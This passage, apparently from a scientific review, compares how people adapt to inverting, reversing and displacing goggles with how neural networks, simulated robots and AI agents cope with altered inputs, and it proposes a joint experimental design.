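In the late 1990s, researchers in Frankfurt repeated the experiments with tests that did not depend on the wearers' descriptions. For ten days, one man wore prisms that rotated his view by 180°, as Stratton's lenses had. Three others wore Innsbruck-style mirrors for seven to ten days. All four could walk without a stick by the third day, and later they could ride a bicycle and find their way through a crowded department store. Fine movements remained slow, and on the last day copying an object with building bricks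 still took twice as long as before the experiment.

One test used shading. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The same disc looks like a hollow when it is turned upside down. If adaptation had turned the wearers' view upright, their answers should have returned to normal. Three of the men gave reversed answers throughout. The fourth man's answers became inconsistent from the fifth day, with up to 75% fitting the true orientation. None of the four ever said that the world looked upright.

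The men also read phrases printed normally or upside down. Through the goggles, the upside-down print reached their eyes in its usual orientation. They got faster at reading normal print, but at the end of the experiment they still read it more slowly than upside-down print.

The researchers scanned the men's brains for changes in the early visual areas, where neighbouring parts of the cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the view. The men watched a checkered wedge rotate around a central point while the scanner recorded which parts of the cortex responded at each angle. In the three men whose maps the researchers compared, between 65% and 86% of points on the cortex still responded to about the same angle as before the experiment. A full reversal would have brought this figure close to zero, and ordinary differences between scans probably explain why it was below 100%.

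These results are good evidence against a complete return of upright vision within ten days. They don't rule out changes in later visual areas, because the scans mapped only early areas and the brain probably works out shape from shading at an early stage. The scans also could not measure how precisely individual neurons responded. Four people are too few to show that nobody adapts further, and none wore the goggles for nearly as long as Kohler did.

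### Reversing left and right

The strongest evidence that visual maps can change comes from experiments with goggles that swap left and right. Each side of the brain normally responds mainly to the opposite half of the view, so these goggles send an object's image to the wrong side of the brain, whereas a mirror that turns the view upside down leaves it on the usual side.

*Sustained Functional Plasticity can be Induced in Human Parietal Cortex* reports an experiment in which people wore such goggles continuously for two weeks. Their behaviour adapted after seven to ten days. Over the same period, maps in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps guide movement by sight, changed from responding mainly to the opposite half of the view to responding mainly to the half on their own side. If these halves refer to where the image falls on the retina, each side of the brain again represented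 the same side of the real world as before.

Within a day of the participants taking the goggles off, their maps and behaviour returned to normal. When they put the goggles on again, both adapted within a day. The brain had evidently kept the old arrangement while learning the new one, and then kept the new one after vision returned to normal.

In Japan, four students wore left-right reversing goggles for 35 or 39 days, taking them off only to sleep. NICT's *Movie files of the experiment on adaptation to left-right reversing goggles* show one wearer unable to walk straight after a few days but able to ride a bicycle after adapting. In 2004, Miyauchi and colleagues reported from brain scans that the visual cortex on each side of the brain soon began responding to the half of the view on that same side.

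Sugita found a related change in monkeys in 1996. After six weeks of left-right reversed vision, 43 of 119 recorded cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, responded to both halves of the view. Sachse and colleagues present this as evidence of plasticity. However, these cells lacked the usual preferences for a line's orientation and direction of movement. Their response to both halves may therefore have been a sign of impaired function rather than useful adaptation.

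Smaller rotations can also alter basic vision. Gilinsky describes an experiment by Fiorentini, Ghez and Maffei in which people wore prisms that tilted their view by 30° or 45° for five to seven days. All of them said the tilt became less noticeable. People can normally detect vertical lines at lower contrast than slanted ones, and this difference shrank in the adapted wearers. This suggests a change in vision itself, though it doesn't show that the tilted view ever looked fully upright.

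Animals do not always adapt to altered vision. When researchers surgically rotated the eyes of kittens and adult cats, the animals largely stopped using vision within a few days. Cells in their primary visual cortex became less responsive and less selective. When the researchers restored normal vision, the cells recovered in the adult cats but not in the kittens.

The conflicting human findings on upright vision are easier to reconcile than they seem. People could guide their movements with changed parietal maps while their early visual maps stay the same. Sekiyama and colleagues (2000) write in *Body image as a visuomotor transformation device* that enough exposure to reversed vision restores both behaviour and the harmony between sight and touch. Stratton used "upright vision" to mean this harmony, which does not require the early visual maps to reverse.

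### Prisms that shift the view

Wedge prisms shift the view to one side without reversing it, and people adapt to them within minutes. In the usual experiment, a person points at a target through prisms that make it appear, say, 10° to the right of its true position. The first attempt lands too far to the right, but the error shrinks with practice. When the person takes the prisms off, the next attempts land too far to the left, an aftereffect that fades with further pointing.

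The error can shrink in two ways. First, people may notice that they are missing to the right and deliberately aim further left. This can work at once, but they can also stop as soon as they know the prisms are gone. The second way is a gradual realignment of the senses, which changes how the seen direction of an object relates to the felt position of the arm. Realignment continues to affect pointing after the prisms come off, so an aftereffect is better evidence of it than a reduction in error.

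An aftereffect in pointing can come from a change in vision or in the felt position of the arm. Researchers can test the felt position of the arm by asking people to point straight ahead with their eyes closed, and test vision by asking them to say when a light in a dark room is straight ahead. A person whose sense of arm position has shifted may point accurately through the prisms even if the scene looks as displaced as before.

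*Visual adaptation* (Hoffmann, 2005) describes an experiment by Held and Freedman in which people wearing wedge prisms either reached for targets themselves or had their arm moved by an external force. Only those who moved actively showed aftereffects. Later researchers mostly concluded that active movement makes adaptation easier but isn't essential.

The effects of prism adaptation can extend beyond pointing. Some people with brain damage neglect everything on their left. After practising pointing with prisms, such patients showed more awareness of that side in tests of reading and drawing. Prisms also alter brain activity in people without brain damage. *Choosing Sides* reviews a study in which brief exposure to prisms that shift the view to the right made part of the left parietal cortex respond more to targets on the left, on the right and in the centre. The corresponding part of the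 right parietal cortex responded less to targets on the right and in the centre. The study found no such shift between hemispheres during tests of short-term memory.

### Why a reversal is harder to learn

Lillicrap, Moreno-Briseño and colleagues (2013), in *Adapting to inversion of the visual field*, offer an explanation for why people adapt to a displaced view in minutes but take weeks to adapt to an inverted one. A simple rule for correcting a movement is

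*u*′ = *u* − *ηse*,

where *u* is the current motor command, *u*′ is the next one, *e* is the error the person sees, and *η* sets the size of the correction. The factor *s* is the brain's estimate of how a change in the command affects the visible error, which the researchers call a sensitivity derivative.

Suppose a person looking through a prism that shifts the whole view reaches for a target straight ahead and lands 4 cm to the right of it. The prism shifts the images of the hand and the target together, so the hand still appears to the right of the target. The rule the person used to correct errors before the shift therefore still works. If they correct half of the visible error each time, the next attempts land 2 cm and then 1 cm to the right.

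With goggles that swap left and right, the hand appears 4 cm to the left. The same rule now moves the hand further right, so the next attempts land 6 cm and then 9 cm away. To adapt, the person has to reverse the sign of *s*, which means changing how they learn from errors as well as the movement itself. One of Kohler's participants had this problem when he tried to walk along the middle of a path. Each correction took him further towards the edge until he noticed the mistake, so he walked in a zigzag. Kohler recorded advice for such wearers to "always do the opposite".

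Lillicrap and colleagues tested two kinds of model of how people adapt to inverted vision. In the first, the brain never updates *s*, its estimate of how a change in motor command affects error, so its corrections should keep making performance worse. Models in which the brain relearns *s* predict that performance should get worse at first, then improve smoothly and stay stable. People's pointing did get worse and then better, but it improved unevenly and was still unstable after eight days of inverted vision. The researchers concluded that neither kind of model explains the results well, and that people probably combine deliberate strategies with learning they are not aware of.

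Barton, Treister and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical visuomotor adaptation to reversed visual input*, conclude from earlier studies that people seem to find it harder to adapt to swapping left and right than to swapping top and bottom. They also had 75 people do reaching and navigation tasks while wearing goggles that reversed left and right. Carriers of a gene variant linked to less brain plasticity learned faster than non-carriers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A single comparison between genetic groups is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that early progress doesn't depend only on the brain's capacity to rewire itself.

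### Rotating colours instead of positions

In another pilot study, two researchers wore a helmet with a camera and video goggles that changed the colours of everything they saw. The study tested several kinds of adaptation separately, and they did not all occur together.

The wearers' colour constancy, the tendency of an object to keep the same apparent colour in different light, adapted to the new colours. Their aesthetic judgements began to adapt too. One wearer's hand stopped looking strange to him, although it appeared purple. But the researchers found no evidence that the meanings of colour words had adapted, and neither wearer clearly reported that colours looked the way they used to.

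They also tested how memory affects the colours people see. If people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually make it slightly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. One man's settings were on average 3.5% saturated in the direction opposite to each object's usual colour before he wore the goggles, and 0.5% afterwards. The change also affected pictures of objects he had not seen while wearing the goggles, such as fire engines.

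This might mean he had started to learn new colours for familiar objects, or only that his old associations had weakened. The researchers thought he had begun to learn new ones, partly because his settings for broccoli moved away from grey instead of towards it. But the evidence comes from one person, since technical problems made the other man's results on this test unusable. It does show that a measurable effect of colour on perception can change without the person reporting that colours look normal again.

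### Stable behaviour with changing neural activity

Representational drift, which the theory section discussed for artificial networks, also occurs in animals. Researchers can now follow the same neurons for weeks or months while an animal performs a familiar task. In a review of these studies, van der Veldt and colleagues report that many neurons gradually change what they respond to, but the information that can be read from a large group of them often remains much more stable.

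Drift is fastest in the hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories, and usually slower in areas close to sensory input or movement. It depends on experience as well as time. In one study, drift in the hippocampus was faster when animals returned to the same environment regularly. In another, exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift in their representation of a familiar one.

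Some representations hardly drift. Bats that fly fixed routes have very stable neural maps of them, and neurons in monkeys that respond to faces can keep their preferences for months. In zebra finches, activity in an area that controls song can drift while the birds practise alone, but changes very little when they perform. Some apparent drift may also come from small differences in what animals sense or do between recording sessions. Even so, studies of individual neurons after weeks in goggles need a control group with normal vision, just as studies of retrained networks need a control copy.

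Brain-computer interfaces allow a more direct test, because researchers choose the rule that turns neural activity into movement. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) had monkeys move a cursor using the recorded activity of neurons in their motor cortex, then changed the rule. The monkeys could learn a new rule within hours if it used combinations of activity that the neurons already tended to produce, but they learned much less well if it required unfamiliar combinations.

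Golub and colleagues (2018) found that monkeys learning the easier rules mostly kept the same set of activity patterns but used them for different intended movements. To move the cursor left, for example, a monkey might produce a pattern that it had previously used to move it in another direction. Behaviour can therefore recover by reusing existing activity patterns in new ways, at least over a few hours. These experiments changed the effect of neural activity rather than what the animals saw, so they don't show that people adapt to goggles in the same way.

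## Where the comparison with perceptual adaptation holds and where it fails

People wearing inverting goggles and networks with altered inputs can both regain their performance without returning to their earlier internal state. The men in Frankfurt learned to ride a bicycle wearing them without their early visual maps inverting, and a vision transformer got better at classifying blurred photographs without its patch features returning to normal.

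In both cases, good performance can also hide what has and hasn't changed. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* (Abdelghani and Tweed, 2010) describes an experiment by Gritsenko and Kalaska in which people practised reaching for targets with left and right reversed. They learned to reach stationary targets, but when a target jumped in the middle of a reach, their first corrections often still went the wrong way. Testing only with stationary targets would not have revealed this, just as measuring a network's accuracy on one task may not reveal that a second readout no longer works.

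These similarities don't show that people and networks adapt in the same way.

### The case for a closer analogy

Achille and colleagues defend a closer analogy. They point out that adults can adapt to an inverted view, and that early training on upside-down photographs did no lasting harm to their image classifier. Their best argument is that this result fits a wider pattern. Early blur did lasting damage to the network, as a cataract in infancy can do to a child's eyesight. The damage depended on when the blur occurred, much as the damage to kittens' vision depends on the age at which they lose the use of one eye. Pure noise did less harm than blur, just as raising animals in the dark can do less harm than letting them see badly.

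Neural networks lack the biochemistry that usually explains such critical periods in animals. Achille and colleagues therefore suggest that the pattern depends on what the altered images contain. Flipping an image preserves its fine detail, so both networks and animals should recover from it.

This argument is weakest for flipped images. The network saw upside-down images from the start of training and upright ones later, whereas people who wear inverting goggles have had years of normal vision. Kittens with surgically rotated eyes are a closer match, and cells in their visual cortex did not recover when normal vision returned. The surgery may have done other harm, but the result doesn't fit the simple prediction that cells should recover because rotation preserves fine detail. The parallel for blur is also weaker than it first seemed, since Pawlak almost eliminated the damage by raising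 the learning rate.

### How errors guide learning

A person wearing inverting goggles acts and sees the result. Lillicrap and colleagues argue that inversion is hard to adapt to because it reverses the sign of the relationship between movements and visible errors.

Fine-tuning with labels doesn't have this problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by one weight *w*, and the correct answer is *t*. The usual training step is

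*w*′ = *w* − *η*(*wx* − *t*)*x*,

where *η* is the learning rate. Let *w*, *x* and *t* all be 1, so the network is correct. If the input then changes sign, the output becomes −1 and the error has a size of 2. But the input also appears at the end of the formula, so its change of sign makes the update go the right way. With *η* at 0.25, the error shrinks to 1.5 and then to 1.125. People's errors under inverted vision grew before they shrank.

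Abdelghani and Tweed showed that people can relearn the relationship between their actions and what they see by using visible errors. Five people moved a cursor with a joystick that worked backwards in both directions, while the target jumped once during each movement. This reversed the effect of their actions rather than the image, but in both cases a habitual correction makes the error larger. At first, they often moved the wrong way. After 3,000 to 4,000 attempts, their initial aim and their corrections were no longer detectably different from those under normal control. People also learned a harder mapping that combined a mirror reflection with a 30° rotation, but none of them could describe it afterwards, so deliberate strategy probably doesn't explain all of their learning.

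During test-time adaptation, a network has neither labels nor feedback on the results of its predictions. A person who reaches for a cup and misses can see the mistake, but a network that becomes more confident in a wrong label gets no signal that the label is wrong.

The analogy would be stronger if an artificial agent that learned only from the results of its actions adapted quickly to a displaced view but at first got worse under a reversed one. If it improved from the first attempt under both, it would be learning differently from people. A classifier that takes longer to learn flips than displacements isn't good evidence for the analogy, because a convolutional network handles displacement easily for reasons unrelated to error signals.

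### Returning to the old input

When people take off prisms or goggles they have adapted to, they make errors for a while and then recover. People who wore left-right reversing goggles also adapted faster the second time they wore them, so they had kept something of both the normal and the reversed arrangements.

A network may not keep both the old mapping and the new one. Suppose a convolutional network classifies 90% of upright photographs correctly and 40% of upside-down ones. If it adapts by flipping all its kernels, it will respond to upright photographs exactly as it used to respond to upside-down ones, because flipping both the kernels and the image leaves the response unchanged. It will then classify 90% of upside-down photographs correctly but only 40% of upright ones. This is a perfect aftereffect, but the network has lost the old mapping and won't recover it without further training.

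The vision transformer fine-tuned on blur lost little or no accuracy on clean photographs. But van der Veldt and colleagues point out that networks that learn a series of tasks without special precautions generally forget the earlier ones quickly, whereas animals can keep a behaviour for months while the neural activity behind it drifts. One precaution is to confine new learning to directions of activity that the old task doesn't use. This may be difficult for upside-down photographs, which contain many of the same edges and textures as upright ones.

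If engineers restore a network's saved weights or remove the examples from its prompt, no trace of the adaptation remains, so the network shows no aftereffect and should adapt no faster the second time.

A fair test of the analogy with perceptual adaptation would switch a network between upright and inverted images several times and let it keep learning throughout. The analogy would be supported if the network made errors only briefly after each switch and recovered faster each time. The control would be a network trained for as long on upright images.

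### Layers and brain areas

Lee and colleagues found that tuning only the first block of a network often worked best for corrupted photographs. This doesn't show where a network would adapt if every layer could change, let alone that people adapt to goggles in early visual cortex. The comparison is also limited because noise and blur damage an image, while goggles rearrange it.

The human evidence mostly points to changes in later areas, such as the parietal cortex. The main exception is *Global plasticity in adult visual cortex following reversal of visual input* (Sugita, 1996), which reported changes in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, but these may have been a sign of impaired function.

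Even if visual cortex takes part in adaptation, its own map of the visual field need not change. The superior colliculus, which is evolutionarily older than cortex, aligns a map of the visual field with a map of the movements that turn an animal towards what it sees. Jones and Scanziani (2026), in *Novel visuomotor adaptation paradigm reveals a role of visual cortex*, link visual cortex to the adaptation of innate behaviour in mice. Their work is relevant to an old hypothesis that cortex helps animals adapt by acting on older pathways like this one. If so, cortex would be changing the equivalent of a network's readout.

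Where the changes must occur also depends on the network's architecture. Exactly undoing a vertical flip requires changes throughout a convolutional network, but only at the input of a fully connected network or a vision transformer. None of these networks is an obvious model of the brain. Cells in early visual cortex, like units in a convolutional layer, respond to small patches of the view. But the brain has no mechanism that forces cells at different positions to use identical weights, so it can't flip one kernel and apply the change everywhere.

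Researchers could fine-tune all three kinds of network on the same inverted scenes, with every layer free to change. The analogy would look stronger if the early layers in all three kept their old responses while later layers changed. If the results differed between architectures, a match between people and one architecture might be a coincidence.

### How things look

Human studies of perceptual adaptation are partly about what people experience, and the evidence on this conflicts. Some people who wore inverting goggles in Innsbruck reported upright vision after about a week. In Japanese experiments of similar length, people's awareness that their view was transposed remained stronger than their sense that the new view was real.

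A probe can show that a layer contains information about which way up a scene is, but not how the scene looks to the network, or whether it looks like anything. If a model writes "the picture is upside down", that doesn't settle either question, because the model learned to produce such sentences from text and labelled images.

Tests of perception that don't rely on descriptions are easier to apply to networks. The Frankfurt researchers asked wearers whether shaded discs looked like bumps or hollows. A network could learn the same judgement from upright images and then adapt to inverted images on another task. If its judgements of inverted discs returned to normal without further training on discs, some of the processing the two tasks share would have adapted. If its judgements stayed reversed, the network would resemble most of the wearers in this respect.

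### Earlier experience

A network may process an altered image correctly because its training data included similar ones. Large collections of photographs contain rotated, noisy and blurred pictures, and engineers often add altered copies. A network that seems to adapt quickly may therefore be using an ability it learned during training.

People also have relevant experience, such as using mirrors and lying on their side, but few have spent days acting while seeing the world upside down. To measure the effect of experience on a network, researchers could train one copy without inverted images and another with a small share of them, then invert the inputs of both. If only the second copy recovered quickly, its speed would be weak evidence of how fast a network learns something new.

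### Simulated robots with swapped eyes

Some artificial systems come closer to the goggle experiments. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo simulated robots that had to approach a series of lights. He used artificial evolution, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful designs, to select robots that approached the lights while keeping each artificial neuron's activity within a set range. When a neuron's activity left this range, its connections began to change.

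The robots evolved with normal vision. Di Paolo then swapped their left and right sensors, and they could no longer approach the lights. In most cases the swap also pushed neurons out of range, so their connections changed, and after a long period of failure the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

The model reproduces an initial failure and a slow recovery without labels, in robots that had never experienced the inversion. However, instability inside the robot is a useful error signal only if it accompanies bad behaviour. A robot could settle into a stable state while still moving away from the light. Later robots, selected to be stable when they behaved correctly and unstable when they did not, adapted much better.

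In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010) modelled a person who repeatedly puts on and takes off reversing goggles by swapping a robot's two light sensors every 250 seconds. The robot's controller had only three neurons, so they could follow its internal activity in detail.

The robot approached the lights reliably throughout with normal vision, but when its sensors were swapped, it failed at first and improved over about 10,000 seconds. This time course is weak evidence about people, because the selection procedure had explicitly rewarded early failure and later success under inversion. These robots had also been exposed to the inversion during evolution, unlike Di Paolo's.

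Adapting to swapped sensors also changed the robot's neural activity under normal vision, even though it still behaved well there. By the end, it used one set of connections for both conditions. Its activity was drawn towards four regions in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 with normal vision and 1, 2, 3, 4 with swapped sensors. The robot could also switch between conditions without its neurons going out of range, so switching no longer changed its connections.

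This resembles how people learn to switch between normal and reversed vision, and it is a clear case of a representation changing while behaviour stays the same. Santos and colleagues caution against generalising from it. In a network of three fully connected neurons, almost any adjustment affects the whole network, whereas a brain may be able to keep the two kinds of activity separate.

### Agents that ignore the order of their inputs

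Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents that can keep working when their inputs are shuffled while they act. Each sensor reading, or each small patch of the screen, goes to its own copy of the same small network. An attention layer then combines the results into a shared code,

*m* = *σ*(*QK*ᵀ)*V*,

where *Q* is fixed, each row of *K* and *V* comes from one input, and *σ* is a simple function. This amounts to adding up one contribution from each input. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, shuffling the inputs leaves *m* the same. The agent identifies each reading from how it changes over time and how it responds to the agent's own actions.

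Tang and Ha shuffled the five inputs to an ordinary network that had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and its score fell from 593 to 38. Their own agent scored 472 with the inputs in order and 471 with them shuffled. They also reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during each run.

| Task | No reshuffling | Every 500 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 472 | 407 | 242 | 107 |
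| Walking on four legs | 2,576 | 2,548 | 2,406 | 2,053 |
| Driving a car | 801 | 805 | 768 | 732 |
| Playing Pong | 21 | 18 | −10 | −20 |

In the pole and walking tasks, each small network stores a memory of its recent readings. After a reshuffle, that memory comes from a different sensor than the one now feeding the network, so the agent needs time to identify its inputs again. The weights never change during this recovery, although it looks like adaptation from the outside. The internal code returns because of how Tang and Ha designed the network. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) speeds up the training of such agents but keeps the same design.

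Unlike people, the agents also should not get faster at switching with practice. A return to the original order is another reshuffle for them, so it should disrupt them about as much as the first one did. Researchers can test both predictions.

*Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (2022) found that agents coped much less well with shuffled outputs than with shuffled inputs, because the next action after each shuffle of the outputs is effectively random. An agent has to try an action to find out what it now does. This is closer to the problem that a person in reversing goggles faces.

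### A language model with flipped cameras

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot without training for the task. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the numerical position of each gripper, then chose where to move. The researchers selected eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object and altered its inputs or controls without explaining the change.

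The model succeeded in all eight scenes when the images were flipped top to bottom, in six when they were mirrored left to right, and in four when the directions of its movement coordinates were reversed. The task resembles the goggle experiments in that the model acts and sees the result, and the gripper positions stay correct when the images are flipped, much as people in goggles can still feel where their hands are.

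With one attempt per scene, the differences between conditions are too small to rank them reliably. Zhang and colleagues also note that success could come from existing robustness or repeated attempts as well as from adaptation. One successful run with reversed coordinates offers some evidence of adaptation, because the model wrote that it had been judging forward and back the wrong way round. However, the reversal also changed the coordinate limits in the model's instructions, which may have given it a clue. The study didn't measure internal activity. It also can't show whether practice would have made a second adaptation faster, because the model kept no memory between runs.

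### A design that would make the two cases comparable

A fair comparison would give people and artificial agents the same task and the same information. Both could guide a simulated arm to objects using camera images and the arm's position, with people seeing the images through a headset. Neither would receive labels. Researchers would test agents with several architectures, let them keep learning throughout, and train at least one copy of each architecture on data without inverted scenes.

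The researchers would then displace the images, reverse them left to right or turn them upside down. Each experimental group would go from normal to altered images and back at least twice, while control groups practised for just as long with normal images. Some tests, such as tests with jumping targets or shaded discs, would give no feedback, so nobody could learn the answers during the test.

| Measurement | Result that would support the analogy | Result that would count against it |
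|---|---|---|
| Displaced and reversed images | Both learn displacement quickly, and their errors at first grow under reversal | Agents improve from the first attempt under both |
| Return to normal images | Both make brief errors in the opposite direction, then recover | Agents show no aftereffect, or have to relearn the task from scratch |
| Second exposure | Both adapt faster than the first time | Only people adapt faster |
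| Tests without feedback | Both fail and recover on the same tests | Agents recover on tests that people continue to fail |
| Internal activity for matched scenes | Early responses stay altered in both while later ones change | Agents restore their early responses and people do not |

Researchers would compare internal activity by fitting decoders to brain scans and to the agents' layers before the change, then applying the same decoders, without refitting, after performance had recovered. Scans combine the activity of many neurons, so researchers should average the agents' units into similarly coarse groups. Otherwise, a difference between people and agents might only reflect how precisely each was measured. Researchers could also ask people how the scene looks, but should analyse those answers separately because nothing in the agents' activity is comparable.
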